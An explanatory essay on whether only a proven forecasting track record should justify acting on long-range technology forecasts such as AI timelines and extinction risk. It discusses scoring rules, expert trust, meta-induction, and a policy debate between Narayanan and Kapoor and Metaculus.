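# Should only a proven track record justify acting on long-range technology forecasts?

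## What counts as a track record, and what the question asks

Technology forecasting means estimating when a technology will arrive, what it will be able to do and what will change once people use it. Some forecasts can be checked within months. A long-range forecast is about something ten or more years ahead, so governments, companies and individuals have to decide what to do long before anyone can check it. They disagree about how much the forecaster's past results should count in that decision. Much of the recent argument is about artificial intelligence (AI), but the same problem comes up with any technology whose effects are far off.

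Suppose an engineer publishes a detailed argument that a technology now in the laboratory will upend society within fifteen years. The argument looks competent and covers the mechanism, the falling costs and some historical parallels. But the engineer has no track record, because nobody has scored the engineer's forecasts against what happened. A government must decide whether to restrict the technology, a charitable foundation whether to fund research on its dangers, and a student whether to build a career around it.

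Believing the engineer and acting on the forecast are separate matters. The government, the foundation and the student could all accept the same probability, say 10%, and still act differently. If the forecast proved wrong, the student might have spent a few years in a less rewarding field, while the government might have shut down a useful industry for nothing. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI able to do most economically valuable work at human level or better. They point out that two decision makers who accept identical forecasts can reach different conclusions because they differ in aims, options, constraints and tolerance for risk. They add that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help a decision maker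 judge whether a given measure would change that chance. People who doubt a forecast may also still prepare for it, as a household insures a house that will probably never burn down.

### Three rules about acting

People who ask for a track record before they act may have any of three rules in mind.

Under the strict rule, a forecast should not change what we do unless it is backed by a strong track record. The government, the foundation and the student should therefore all act as if the engineer had never made the forecast.

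Under the proportional rule, a forecast should change what we do only in proportion to the forecaster's demonstrated skill. Suppose 2% of past claims of this kind came true and the engineer puts the chance at 60%. A forecaster with an excellent record might move us most of the way from 2% to 60%. One with a patchy record might move us a tenth of the way, to just under 8%, which could justify a small research grant and little else. One with no record would leave us at 2%. So for the engineer, the proportional rule gives the same answer as the strict one, unless something other than the engineer's own results can count as a record.

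The public-policy rule is narrower, demanding demonstrated reliability only for government measures that impose burdens or limit freedom. It comes from *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay about forecasts of human extinction from AI. The essay draws on political philosophy to argue that a liberal state should not restrict people because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so officials who act on a probability owe the public an explanation of where it came from. Its example is a ban on the open release of AI models, which would impose sacrifices on people and companies to guard against a speculative risk. The essay does not object to companies and other private decision makers using such forecasts. Under this rule, the foundation and the student are free to act, and the government may still take steps that would be worth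 taking even if the danger turned out to be negligible.

Arguments against one of these rules often don't count against the others. For example, it seems absurd to forbid a student to choose an unusual career because of a persuasive argument. That counts against the strict rule, but a defender of the public-policy rule can fully agree with it.

### How a record is made

A track record needs a precise question, a stated probability, an outcome that someone can look up, and a score. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, collected old forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy and found that many lack one or more of these. A forecast from 1977 put the average fuel efficiency of American cars in 2000 at 27 to 29 miles per gallon, which anyone with the right statistics can check. Another, from 1964, predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but nobody can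 say which machines would have counted. The stated probability matters as much as the wording, because someone whose predictions come true half the time has done well if they claimed 50% confidence and poorly if they claimed 90%.

The usual score goes back to Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. For a yes-or-no question, it is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who says 80% ten times averages 0.16 if eight of the events happen. If only five happen, the average is 0.34, worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by saying 50% every time.

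Brier sought a score that forecasters could not improve by misstating their beliefs in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), and the squared gap between forecast and outcome has this property. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely will score 0.16 on average if they say 80%, and a worse 0.20 if they say 100% to sound decisive.

The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is zero for a perfect forecast and falls further below zero as the forecast gets worse. The two scores treat confident errors very differently:

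| Stated probability | Did it happen? | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | yes | 0.04 | −0.22 |
| 80% | no | 0.64 | −1.61 |
| 99% | no | 0.98 | −4.61 |
| 100% | no | 1.00 | minus infinity |

A forecaster who once declares something certain and is wrong can never recover under the logarithmic score, however good the rest of the record.

Calibration is a different property. It is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events given about an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. Brier checked this for 85 rain forecasts. Rain fell 7% of the time when the forecast probability was below 20%, which is reasonable, but only half the time when it was 80% or more. The forecasters could tell wetter days from drier ones, but they were far too confident when they gave rain a high probability.

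Good calibration can also hide a lack of knowledge. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated but tells us nothing about who is more likely to win. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. This forecaster is less well calibrated, since one in five of the "10%" cardinals became pope, but the forecast is more useful. The Brier score, where lower is better, ranks the two correctly by a small margin, with about 0.0085 for the second forecast and 0.0099 for the first.

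Both of those scores look much better than the 0.16 above, but the forecasters who earned them are not necessarily more skilled. Everyone who says "probably not" gets a low score on questions about unlikely events. A score therefore means little until we compare it with a baseline, a simple rule that a forecaster must beat to show skill. Brier's ten sample forecasts of rain averaged 0.095 on the scale used here (his own scale gives figures twice as large). It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.21. The gap between 0.21 and 0.095 is the evidence of skill. For technology forecasts, the baseline might be "no change" or "the present trend continues".

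Difficulty distorts comparisons between forecasters too. Muehlhauser notes that people who forecast weather or sport may have better Brier scores (lower is better) than people who forecast rare disasters because they picked an easier subject. The average score can mislead even when forecasters answer the same questions. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a list with fifty coin-toss questions and fifty about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who knows exactly which rare events will happen but has no insight into the coin tosses averages about 0.125. Another, with a moderate edge on the coin tosses but no insight into the rare events, does better, averaging about 0.1. Someone who wanted warning of rare disasters and chose by average score would therefore pick the forecaster who has no insight into them.

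Researchers can partly correct for differences in question difficulty. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), a study of forecasting tournaments, subtracts the crowd's Brier score from each person's score on the same question, using the median of the previous eleven forecasts by other people as the crowd's forecast. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes an adjustment that ForecastBench, a public contest for AI forecasters, has used. It subtracts an estimate of the question's difficulty from the raw score and adds back the average difficulty. These corrections work when many forecasters answer the same questions, which is seldom the case for an old prediction in a book.

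Luck also affects forecasters' scores. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives a rule of thumb for two people whose probabilities typically differ by about 0.1. Over 100 questions, their average Brier scores must differ by more than 0.02 before we can be fairly confident that one is better. In two real tournaments that used the Brier score, less than 0.01 separated first place from third.

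### Whose record, and on what

Some people show lasting skill at forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues ran large tournaments on world events and identified the most accurate participants, now known as superforecasters. People who propose trusting only proven forecasters usually mean superforecasters. But most questions in Tetlock's Good Judgment Project ran for one to six months, as Muehlhauser reports, and *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) calls superforecasters an imperfect fit for long-term questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that, in a 2022 tournament on risks to humanity, superforecasters were as accurate overall as subject experts on 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

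AI systems now have forecasting track records too. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had accuracy statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single round in 2024, in which individuals worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers. The objection is fair, and the institute had itself warned that the comparison grows less reliable with time. But a contest with fresh human forecasts produced a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question, a gap well within chance, compared with about 20 points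 in the second quarter of 2025. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, takes it as settled that AI equals the best humans on traditional questions, and asks how quickly that success declines on other kinds.

The same doubt applies to every record, human or machine, because a record always covers some particular set of questions. A reference class is the set of past cases that a new case is taken to resemble. An insurer estimating a driver's chance of crashing looks at past accidents among similar drivers. The choice of class is less obvious for stranger events. Tetlock's example is a Greek exit from the euro, which one could class with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions, and each class may suggest a different probability. Judging a forecaster's skill raises the same problem. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable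 to inform policy* describes someone with a superb record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. We would not believe this forecast, because skill at predicting elections does not suggest skill at predicting aliens.

A theory or a method can also have a track record. Hardly anyone who worries about a large asteroid strike asks how well the astronomer did in forecasting tournaments, because their trust rests on a theory and the data behind it. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, can work out from them how often larger ones occur, and can use physics to estimate how big an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. For methods, Albright (2002) found in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* that old forecasts about computing and communications, where steady trends were already visible, had done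 far better than those in other fields. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) likewise calls for decision makers to have confidence in the forecasting method, since only hindsight can show whether a decision was good.

Much of the dispute over AI depends on which of these records people mean. Sarma and colleagues observe that nobody can have a track record on the arrival of AGI, because it has not arrived. They add that good calibration on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to long, vague ones. But they count the steady improvement of AI systems with more computing power and data among the signals that do help prediction. Someone who accepts a method that has worked so far, rather than requiring a proven forecaster, therefore has some evidence to use, though the step from steady improvement to AGI is also disputed.

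A forecaster's poor track record does not settle whether their arguments are sound. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI who came to regard human extinction as almost certain. The essay lists earlier predictions of Yudkowsky's that failed or look overconfident, including one that transformative nanotechnology would probably arrive by 2010. It concludes that readers should give Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk no special weight, but it also calls the arguments highly worthwhile to read and reflect on. A track record helps readers decide how far to take someone's word, which matters most when they cannot judge the argument themselves.

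The engineer's case depends on the reading. The engineer has no scored forecasts, but if the argument extends a cost trend, and such extensions have usually held for similar technologies, the method has a record. In that case, even the proportional rule might allow the foundation to spend something.

Some people think we should act only on forecasts from people with demonstrated skill, because persuasive arguments about the distant future are easy to produce and hard to check. Others think a good argument can be reason enough, whoever makes it. *Forecasting transformative AI* defends this view against the common reaction that such a wild claim about this century "had better be really good". A third group doesn't want the decision to depend on trusting any forecast. Like Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, they ask how to plan sensibly when nobody knows the date.

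## The case for acting only on demonstrated skill

People who demand a track record have to explain why a good argument isn't enough. Suppose a reader finds no mistake in an engineer's case for an upheaval within fifteen years. Defenders of demonstrated skill can agree that the argument looks sound, but they doubt that this is much evidence that the forecast is right.

### How much a persuasive argument proves

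The blogger Scott Alexander describes the problem in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. As a young reader, Alexander read *Ages in Chaos*, in which Immanuel Velikovsky rewrites the history of the ancient Near East. The book seemed so obviously correct that Alexander saw little point in looking for rebuttals. The rebuttals then seemed just as obviously correct, and so did the replies to them. After several more rounds, Alexander tried other rejected theories of ancient history and found some of them almost as convincing as Velikovsky's. They couldn't all be true, because they explained the same things in incompatible ways. For example, the story of Noah's flood was explained as a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit.

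Alexander concluded that, in archaeology, finding an argument convincing was no sign that it was true, and decided to accept what professors in the field believe. Alexander calls this attitude "epistemic learned helplessness". Someone who has it may admit that an argument makes complete sense and still refuse to change their mind.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows when this is reasonable. Take 1,000 claims of the engineer's kind, of which 2%, or 20, are true. Suppose a reader finds the arguments for true claims persuasive 90% of the time and the arguments for false claims persuasive 80% of the time. The reader will end up believing 18 true claims and 784 false ones. The probability that a claim is true, given that it has persuaded this reader, is therefore

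18 / (18 + 784) ≈ 2.2%.

The argument has raised the probability that the claim is true from 2% to 2.2%. If arguments for false claims succeeded only 10% of the time, the reader would believe 98 false claims, and the probability would be 18 / (18 + 98), or 15.5%. If arguments for true claims succeeded every time but arguments for false claims still succeeded 80% of the time, the probability would reach only 2.5%. In Alexander's extreme case, arguments for true and false claims are equally convincing, so the probability stays at 2%.

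The value of a convincing argument as evidence depends largely on how often its reader falls for false ones. Specialists in ancient history can spot Velikovsky's mistakes, so an argument that convinces them is much better evidence than one that convinces a beginner. Readers can find out how gullible they are only if they later learn which arguments were false. Alexander found out by comparing theories that contradicted one another. The correction to a forecast about the distant future may come decades later, so a reader can believe bad arguments for a long time without noticing.

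Most people already decline to act on some arguments they can't rebut. Alexander reports never having heard a coherent rebuttal to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a computer simulation, or met anyone who fully lives by its conclusion. Doctors are similarly cautious about exciting new studies because, by the figures Alexander quotes, between 50% and 90% of medical studies are wrong. They wait for repeated trials and rely on organisations that sift the results, though critics accuse them of ignoring new research.

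Alexander sets limits to this defence. Alexander recommends helplessness to most people most of the time, but still trusts personal judgment in most cases and gives it up only for notoriously deceptive arguments in unfamiliar fields. People who reject whatever sounds strange will reject some truths, including, in some circles, the fact that astrology doesn't work. Alexander is glad that a few people never learn to be helpless, since only they can discover that something basic is wrong and get others to consider it.

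These limits matter for the engineer. A reader who knows the technology well has less reason to ignore the argument than one who doesn't. The doctors' solution is also only partly available. Doctors can wait for more trials, but anyone who waits to see whether a fifteen-year forecast comes true has decided not to act on it.

### Choosing whom to believe

Readers who can't trust their judgment of an argument can try to judge the person making it. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) presents judging the arguments and judging the experts as the two broad ways to decide whom to believe when experts disagree. It calls settling the issue oneself by judging the arguments extremely unpromising, because experts' training gives them a large advantage over the rest of us.

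In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice could have good reason to trust one of two disagreeing experts over the other. He examines five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, assessments of their expertise (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

Experts' arguments give novices the least direct help, since novices often can't check the premises or tell how strongly they support the conclusion. But novices can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, which gives them some reason to think that the first knows more. Goldman warns that quick and polished answers can also come from practice at debating.

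Agreement among experts adds evidence only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose a follower repeats a leader's opinion 80% of the time, whether the leader is right or wrong. Once we know the leader's opinion, we learn nothing more from the follower's agreement. We would learn something if the follower were more likely to agree when the leader was right. So if a hundred people expect an upheaval because they read the same book, their agreement may be little better evidence than one person's opinion. Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement too, because established experts award them to people who have mastered what those experts consider fundamental.

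Evidence of bias is often easier to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues, which examined research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But comparing experts within a field won't reveal a bias they all share, such as a habit of exaggerating findings to attract funding.

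Goldman suggests that track records may be the novice's best evidence of who is an expert. Novices who can't answer a field's questions themselves may still be able to check the experts' answers later, because a question can be hard at one time and easy at another. Very few people living in 2000 could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in the street there that day will know. A novice who sees somebody get such answers right repeatedly can infer that this person knows something, without understanding how. The same inference applies to a mechanic whose repairs work. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there were thousands of possible answers and the expert kept choosing a correct one.

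People who demand demonstrated skill can therefore accept even a prediction 130 years ahead, if the same method has predicted many earlier eclipses.

Goldman admits that novices can only occasionally learn an expert's track record. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to investigate how often an expert witness has been right. But a few verified records can support trust in many other people, because proven experts train students and can judge their colleagues. The engineer might gain some credibility this way from teachers or reviewers who have forecast well.

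All this supports giving track records a great deal of weight, but not requiring one before acting. Goldman treats a track record as one of five kinds of evidence, and when it is missing, the other four can still give a novice some reason to trust one expert over another.

Relying on a short record can also do harm. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated a community of scientists estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. In each round, every scientist tossed the coin, updated an estimate with some random error, and predicted the next toss. Everyone could see everyone else's record. In one version they worked alone, and in another they also moved their estimates towards those of colleagues with the best records. Over 100 rounds, averaged across 600 runs, the scientists who listened to successful colleagues were less accurate than those who worked alone. The most trusted scientists were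 also less reliably the most accurate.

The trouble began in the early rounds, when some scientists built good records by luck. Others copied them, and opinions soon became so similar that it was hard to tell good judgment from bad by later predictions. When Huang made the scientists wait until the 51st round before listening to anyone, accuracy improved greatly. The simulation is very simple. The damage in it also came from scientists copying one another while they were still investigating. An outsider who only compares records would not cause that damage, but could still be misled by it if they trusted the scientists the community most admires.

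Huang's result gives defenders of the strict rule a reason to insist on a strong record, since two or three early successes may mislead people more than no record at all. But Huang doubts that scientists can usually wait for a strong record, because experiments are expensive and many questions produce few predictions to score.

### Weighting predictors by past success

Goldman doesn't say how much more weight a better record deserves. A branch of machine learning called prediction with expert advice offers exact formulas for this, and the philosopher Gerhard Schurz has used them to address David Hume's eighteenth-century question of what justifies us in expecting the future to resemble the past. We can't answer that this expectation has served us well so far, because that assumes what we are trying to prove.

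Schurz proposes that we learn from the past which methods of prediction to rely on, an approach he calls meta-induction. Sterkenburg reconstructs and assesses it in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*. We consider every available predictor, whether scientist, simple rule or fortune-teller, and give more weight to those that have done better. Although nobody can prove that any of them will succeed in future, someone who combines them in the right way will provably do almost as well as the best of them in the long run, whatever happens.

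Copying the most successful predictor so far can fail. Suppose one predictor always says yes, another always says no, and events go against whichever is in the lead. Someone who copies the leader is wrong every time, even though one of the two predictors is right at least half the time.

The solution is to hedge by averaging the forecasts. A widely used method gives each predictor a weight proportional to exp(−ηL), where L is the predictor's total loss so far, such as the sum of its Brier scores, and η (eta) sets how quickly the weights shift toward the better predictors. With η = 1, two predictors whose Brier scores have averaged 0.1 and 0.2 over ten forecasts have total losses of 1 and 2, so their weights are 73% and 27%. If the better one now forecasts a 70% chance and the worse one 20%, the combined forecast is about 57%. After 100 forecasts with the same averages, the better predictor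 has more than 99.9% of the weight.

The guarantee concerns regret, which is the gap between the average loss of the combined forecast and that of the predictor who turns out to have been best. If each loss lies between 0 and 1 and averaging forecasts never makes the loss worse than the average of their losses, then with N predictors, T resolved forecasts and a suitable η, the average regret is at most

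√(ln N / 2T).

This holds for every possible sequence of events, even one that an opponent has designed to make the method fail. Sterkenburg explains that no method can guarantee regret that shrinks at a faster rate for all such losses, but that some scores, including the squared gap behind the Brier score, do allow a faster rate. For yes-or-no questions and the Brier score, a slightly different way of combining forecasts brings the limit down to ln N / 2T. With ten predictors, the two limits are as follows:

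| Resolved forecasts | General limit on average regret | Limit for the Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

The combined forecast is guaranteed to be nearly as good as the best predictor after 1,000 forecasts, but the guarantee is almost worthless after four. At that point its Brier score may be up to 0.29 worse than the best predictor's, while always saying 50% guarantees a score of 0.25. These are worst-case limits, and the method may do much better in practice. But a rule for learning from results is of little use with so few of them, and four fifteen-year forecasts take sixty years if each is made after the last one resolves. Making many forecasts at once produces more results, but the first still arrive only after fifteen years.

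The method also doesn't favour the strict rule when records are missing. Before the first result, the usual version gives every predictor the same weight, so if the pool contained only the engineer and the rule "no change", the engineer's forecast would get half the weight. A defender of demonstrated skill could reply that the pool should also contain the success rate of earlier claims of this kind, which does have a record if enough such claims have resolved. Adding it would pull the combined forecast back towards the 2% starting point in the earlier example. But the defender would then have to say which earlier claims resemble the engineer's, and the theorem provides no way to choose them.

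Meta-induction is also guaranteed only to do about as well as the best predictor in its pool, even if every predictor there is bad. Sterkenburg thinks that Schurz's argument achieves a lot, but that it relies on a strong assumption about the past success of science and justifies following scientific method only for now. Meta-induction is therefore closest to the proportional rule, and it gives good reason to trust long records over short ones.

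### What a government owes the people it restricts

A government that acts on a mistaken forecast can make everyone bear the consequences. This worries the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who object in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* to using probabilities of human extinction from AI to justify public measures.

Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways a forecaster might convince a sceptic: point to a reference class of similar past events, derive the probability from a theory, or offer a personal judgment backed by a track record. They argue that all three fail for forecasts of extinction from AI.

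Narayanan and Kapoor admit that no event has a perfect reference class, or set of similar past events, and that some events have better ones than others. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% with the choice of data, which is good enough for an insurer. Political upheavals are harder to forecast, and extinction from AI is harder still. Forecasters have compared it with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

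Proponents argue that theory is no better a guide. Some researchers have estimated how much computing AGI will need by assuming that it must perform about as many computations as a human brain, a number that must itself be guessed. Even if both the assumption and the guess were right, they would not show whether people could keep control of AGI.

That leaves personal judgment, and people's estimates differ widely. In the 2022 tournament on risks to humanity, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%. The participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor examined the participants' reasons and found mostly speculation, with no quantitative models behind it. They also argue that track records can't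 show whom to believe, partly because ordinary scores barely penalise a forecaster who greatly exaggerates very small risks.

A weak estimate can do more harm when it justifies a law, because people have to obey the law whether or not they believe the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore insist on reasons that people can accept, especially when the burdens are heavy and fall more on some people than on others. If those reasons include a probability, the forecaster has to explain it, because otherwise the government is asking people to give something up on the basis of a guess.

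People who would act only on demonstrated skill are more cautious about unproven forecasters' probability guesses when the possible harm is large. A standard cost-benefit calculation multiplies the harm by its probability, so with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk can seem to justify stopping AI development. An official who uses 1% instead of 0.01% makes the expected harm a hundred times larger. If nothing supports one number over the other, an arbitrary choice may decide the policy.

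Narayanan and Kapoor's position is less strict than a rule that only a proven track record can justify action. They exempt private decisions, and they don't require a personal record where there is a good reference class or a tested theory, as there is for asteroid strikes. They also welcome forecasts of AI milestones, such as test results or economic effects, and would count demonstrated skill at these as evidence that a forecaster will do well on later ones. For lower-stakes measures, such as preparing for economic disruption, they think it matters less that every reasonable person can accept the forecast.

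Narayanan and Kapoor take predictions seriously. When they wrote in 2024, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted this number only because the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate-level exams, which they considered a poor guide to what AI can do at work. They added that they would support making a safe transition to AGI a global priority if they believed the forecast in its full sense, so their position is the public-policy rule.

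Some people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money to where it does the most good, are stricter. They want charitable grants to meet the standards of evidence-based policy, under which a finding should guide spending only once it has stood up to criticism and, ideally, other researchers have reproduced it. A vivid story about how AI will develop isn't enough, because somebody else can write an equally coherent story with a different ending. A forecasting model built for the occasion isn't enough either, because people can adjust its assumptions to get the result they want. Supporters and opponents of a new railway, for example, can each produce a spreadsheet that supports their case by changing the expected number of passengers. And since money for AI safety could go to programmes with well-tested benefits, people who defend spending it on AI safety should have to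 show that this does more good.

This warning about stories and spreadsheets is fair, but donors need an estimate for both options to compare grants. Suppose a tested health programme saves ten lives for a given sum, and backers of a speculative project claim it will save 1,000 for the same sum. A sceptical donor might cut the second figure by 99.5%, to five lives, and choose the health programme. A donor who cut it by 95% would still expect fifty lives and choose the speculative project. Poor evidence justifies a large cut, but donors who exclude the project from the start never consider how large the cut should be.

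Another objection is that the unreliability of forecasts also undermines Narayanan and Kapoor's own conclusions. They write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction, and promise to argue for this in a later essay. A reader commenting on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* asks how they can know this if nobody can estimate the risk. The reader accepts that policies should do more good than harm if the risk is negligible, but thinks they should also do so if the risk is high.

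In a footnote about the burden of proof, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters might underestimate the risk as well as overestimate it. They set underestimation aside because people are using high estimates to argue for limits on freedom, and they think whoever wants such limits must justify the numbers behind them. Low estimates would need the same scrutiny if someone used them to argue for restrictions.

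This is a good answer to the question of who has to make the case. A government that can't justify a restriction shouldn't impose it, even if nobody can show that the restriction is useless. But the answer assumes that only restrictions need justifying. People who fear AI can reply that allowing a dangerous technology also imposes a risk on the public, one that most people never agreed to. Whether they are right depends partly on how large the risk is, and nobody can supply that number.

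The burden of proof also doesn't establish that restrictions would increase the risk of extinction, because that claim is itself a forecast about AI and needs its own evidence. Another reader of the essay points out that such evidence would be hard to get, since a government can't judge a policy without knowing what would happen in its absence. For asteroids this is simple, because they will keep coming if we do nothing. But AI companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product, so nobody can say clearly what AI development would look like without efforts to reduce the danger.

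## The case for acting on reasoned argument

People who would act on a good argument know that persuasive arguments often mislead, but they doubt that requiring a track record first lets anyone avoid judging arguments. They think we should examine the engineer's case, put a rough probability on its conclusion and let that probability influence what we do. In their view, ignoring the engineer also involves a guess about the next fifteen years.

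### Probabilities for events that happen once

If an urn holds 400 white balls and 600 black ones, we can check that the chance of drawing a white ball is 40% by drawing many times and counting. We can't check a forecast about the next fifteen years this way, because those years happen only once. A forecaster who put the chance of people landing on Mars before 2050 at 45.11782% would sound absurd, and critics ask why 45% is any better.

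Scott Alexander advises most people to distrust persuasive arguments in unfamiliar fields, but he defends giving numerical probabilities for such forecasts in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He points out that nobody objects if the head of an expert team says people probably won't reach Mars by 2050, but listeners will want to know how unlikely it is. "Very unlikely" describes reaching Pluto by then, and also reaching the Andromeda galaxy, which would require new physics. A space agency might plan differently for a 5% chance and a 25% chance, yet "unlikely" covers both. People who refuse to give a percentage have usually still made a judgement, but one that is harder for others to see.

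A probability estimate doesn't show how much the forecaster knows. Alexander would give heads a 50% chance for a fair coin, for a coin biased in an unknown direction, and for an unidentified process whose outcomes somebody has secretly sorted into "heads" and "tails". In each case, 50% means that he considers the two outcomes equally likely. Readers who want to know how much study went into an estimate have to ask.

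Alexander's best evidence that one-off probabilities are meaningful comes from Samotsvety, a team of very successful forecasters. Suppose the team gives a president a 17% chance of being impeached. Its forecasts are well calibrated, and other good forecasters tend to reach similar numbers independently. An oil trader who relied on the team's numbers would do better over the years than one who always added five percentage points to them. Alexander sees no reason to deny that such a number is the chance of the event.

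This is a good answer to people who think unique events can't have probabilities at all. It gives less support to a probability about 2050, because Samotsvety earned its reputation on questions that have already resolved. Alexander accepts that we should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about Mars or impeachment, but he thinks a number is still the clearest way to report a lightly held opinion.

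Alexander also claims that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. This is less convincing, because the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. With two options, "AI destroys the world" and "it doesn't", that person would give each 50%. If we split the second into "AI helps" and "AI changes little", they would give each of the three a third. In practice nobody is that ignorant, since we know at least, as Alexander points out, that most technologies haven't destroyed the world.

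Other writers accept probabilities for one-off events but doubt that they should be exact. Clifton imagines a friend, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.50496847. Most people would find this silly, and Clifton concludes that the only question left is how imprecise to be. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Should you go with your best guess?* that we should sometimes suspend judgement about which of two outcomes is more likely.

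Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, argues that at least perfectly rational people should assign exact probabilities. Someone who says only that the chance of an event is between 30% and 70% might refuse a bet that wins £12 if the event happens and loses £10 if it doesn't, then refuse a bet on the same terms that it won't happen. Accepting both would have guaranteed them £2. Real people may reasonably accept the risk of missing such a gain. "Somewhere between 1% and 20%" is a sensible response to the engineer, and it still rules out treating the upheaval as impossible.

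### The reply from Metaculus

Molly Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defended forecasts of unprecedented events against criticism from Narayanan and Kapoor. Hickman (2024) notes in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that Narayanan and Kapoor also make claims about the future, but in words such as "negligible", which readers interpret differently.

Hickman illustrates the advantage of numbers with two people who disagree about the risk of extinction from AI. One puts it at one in a million and the other at 10%. Both would worry more if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. The worrier, who had given it an 80% chance, would move only to 10.2%. The size of each change reflects how likely each person had thought the attack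 was.

However, the sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an event that would raise the risk to one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's figure. This error supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had said "negligible" before the attack and "small" after it.

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that a tournament on extinction risk might produce different numbers if somebody repeated it. Hickman replies that forecasts ought to change as evidence comes in. For example, in December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The community's forecast was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February. On 9 February, Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February.

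But forecasters of a war can watch troops gather, and this question resolved within weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor think that extinction from AI offers little comparable evidence. Hickman suggests looking for such evidence in test results, new laws and events in Taiwan, which makes many of the world's chips. Hickman also says that people who are repeatedly surprised by AI progress may deserve less trust when they dismiss AI as hype. That argument relies on track records, so Hickman is closer to the proportional rule than the disagreement suggests.

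Hickman makes a good case that probabilities help officials think. But clearer communication doesn't give a government the justification that Narayanan and Kapoor require for imposing burdens, so Hickman's reply doesn't refute the public-policy rule.

### Carrying on also takes a forecast

A student who ignores the engineer and trains for a forty-year career in the threatened industry is assuming that the industry will last. The student probably has no scored record of forecasting industries forty years ahead. People who follow the strict rule reject the engineer's forecast because it lacks a record, but they often rely instead on an expectation of continuity that lacks one too.

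The economist Tyler Cowen wrote that nobody can foresee the longer-term effects of a technology as radical as AI, and that we should go ahead with it. In his reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander objects that we can't infer safety from ignorance. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, we would have no idea what would happen, and few people would find that reassuring.

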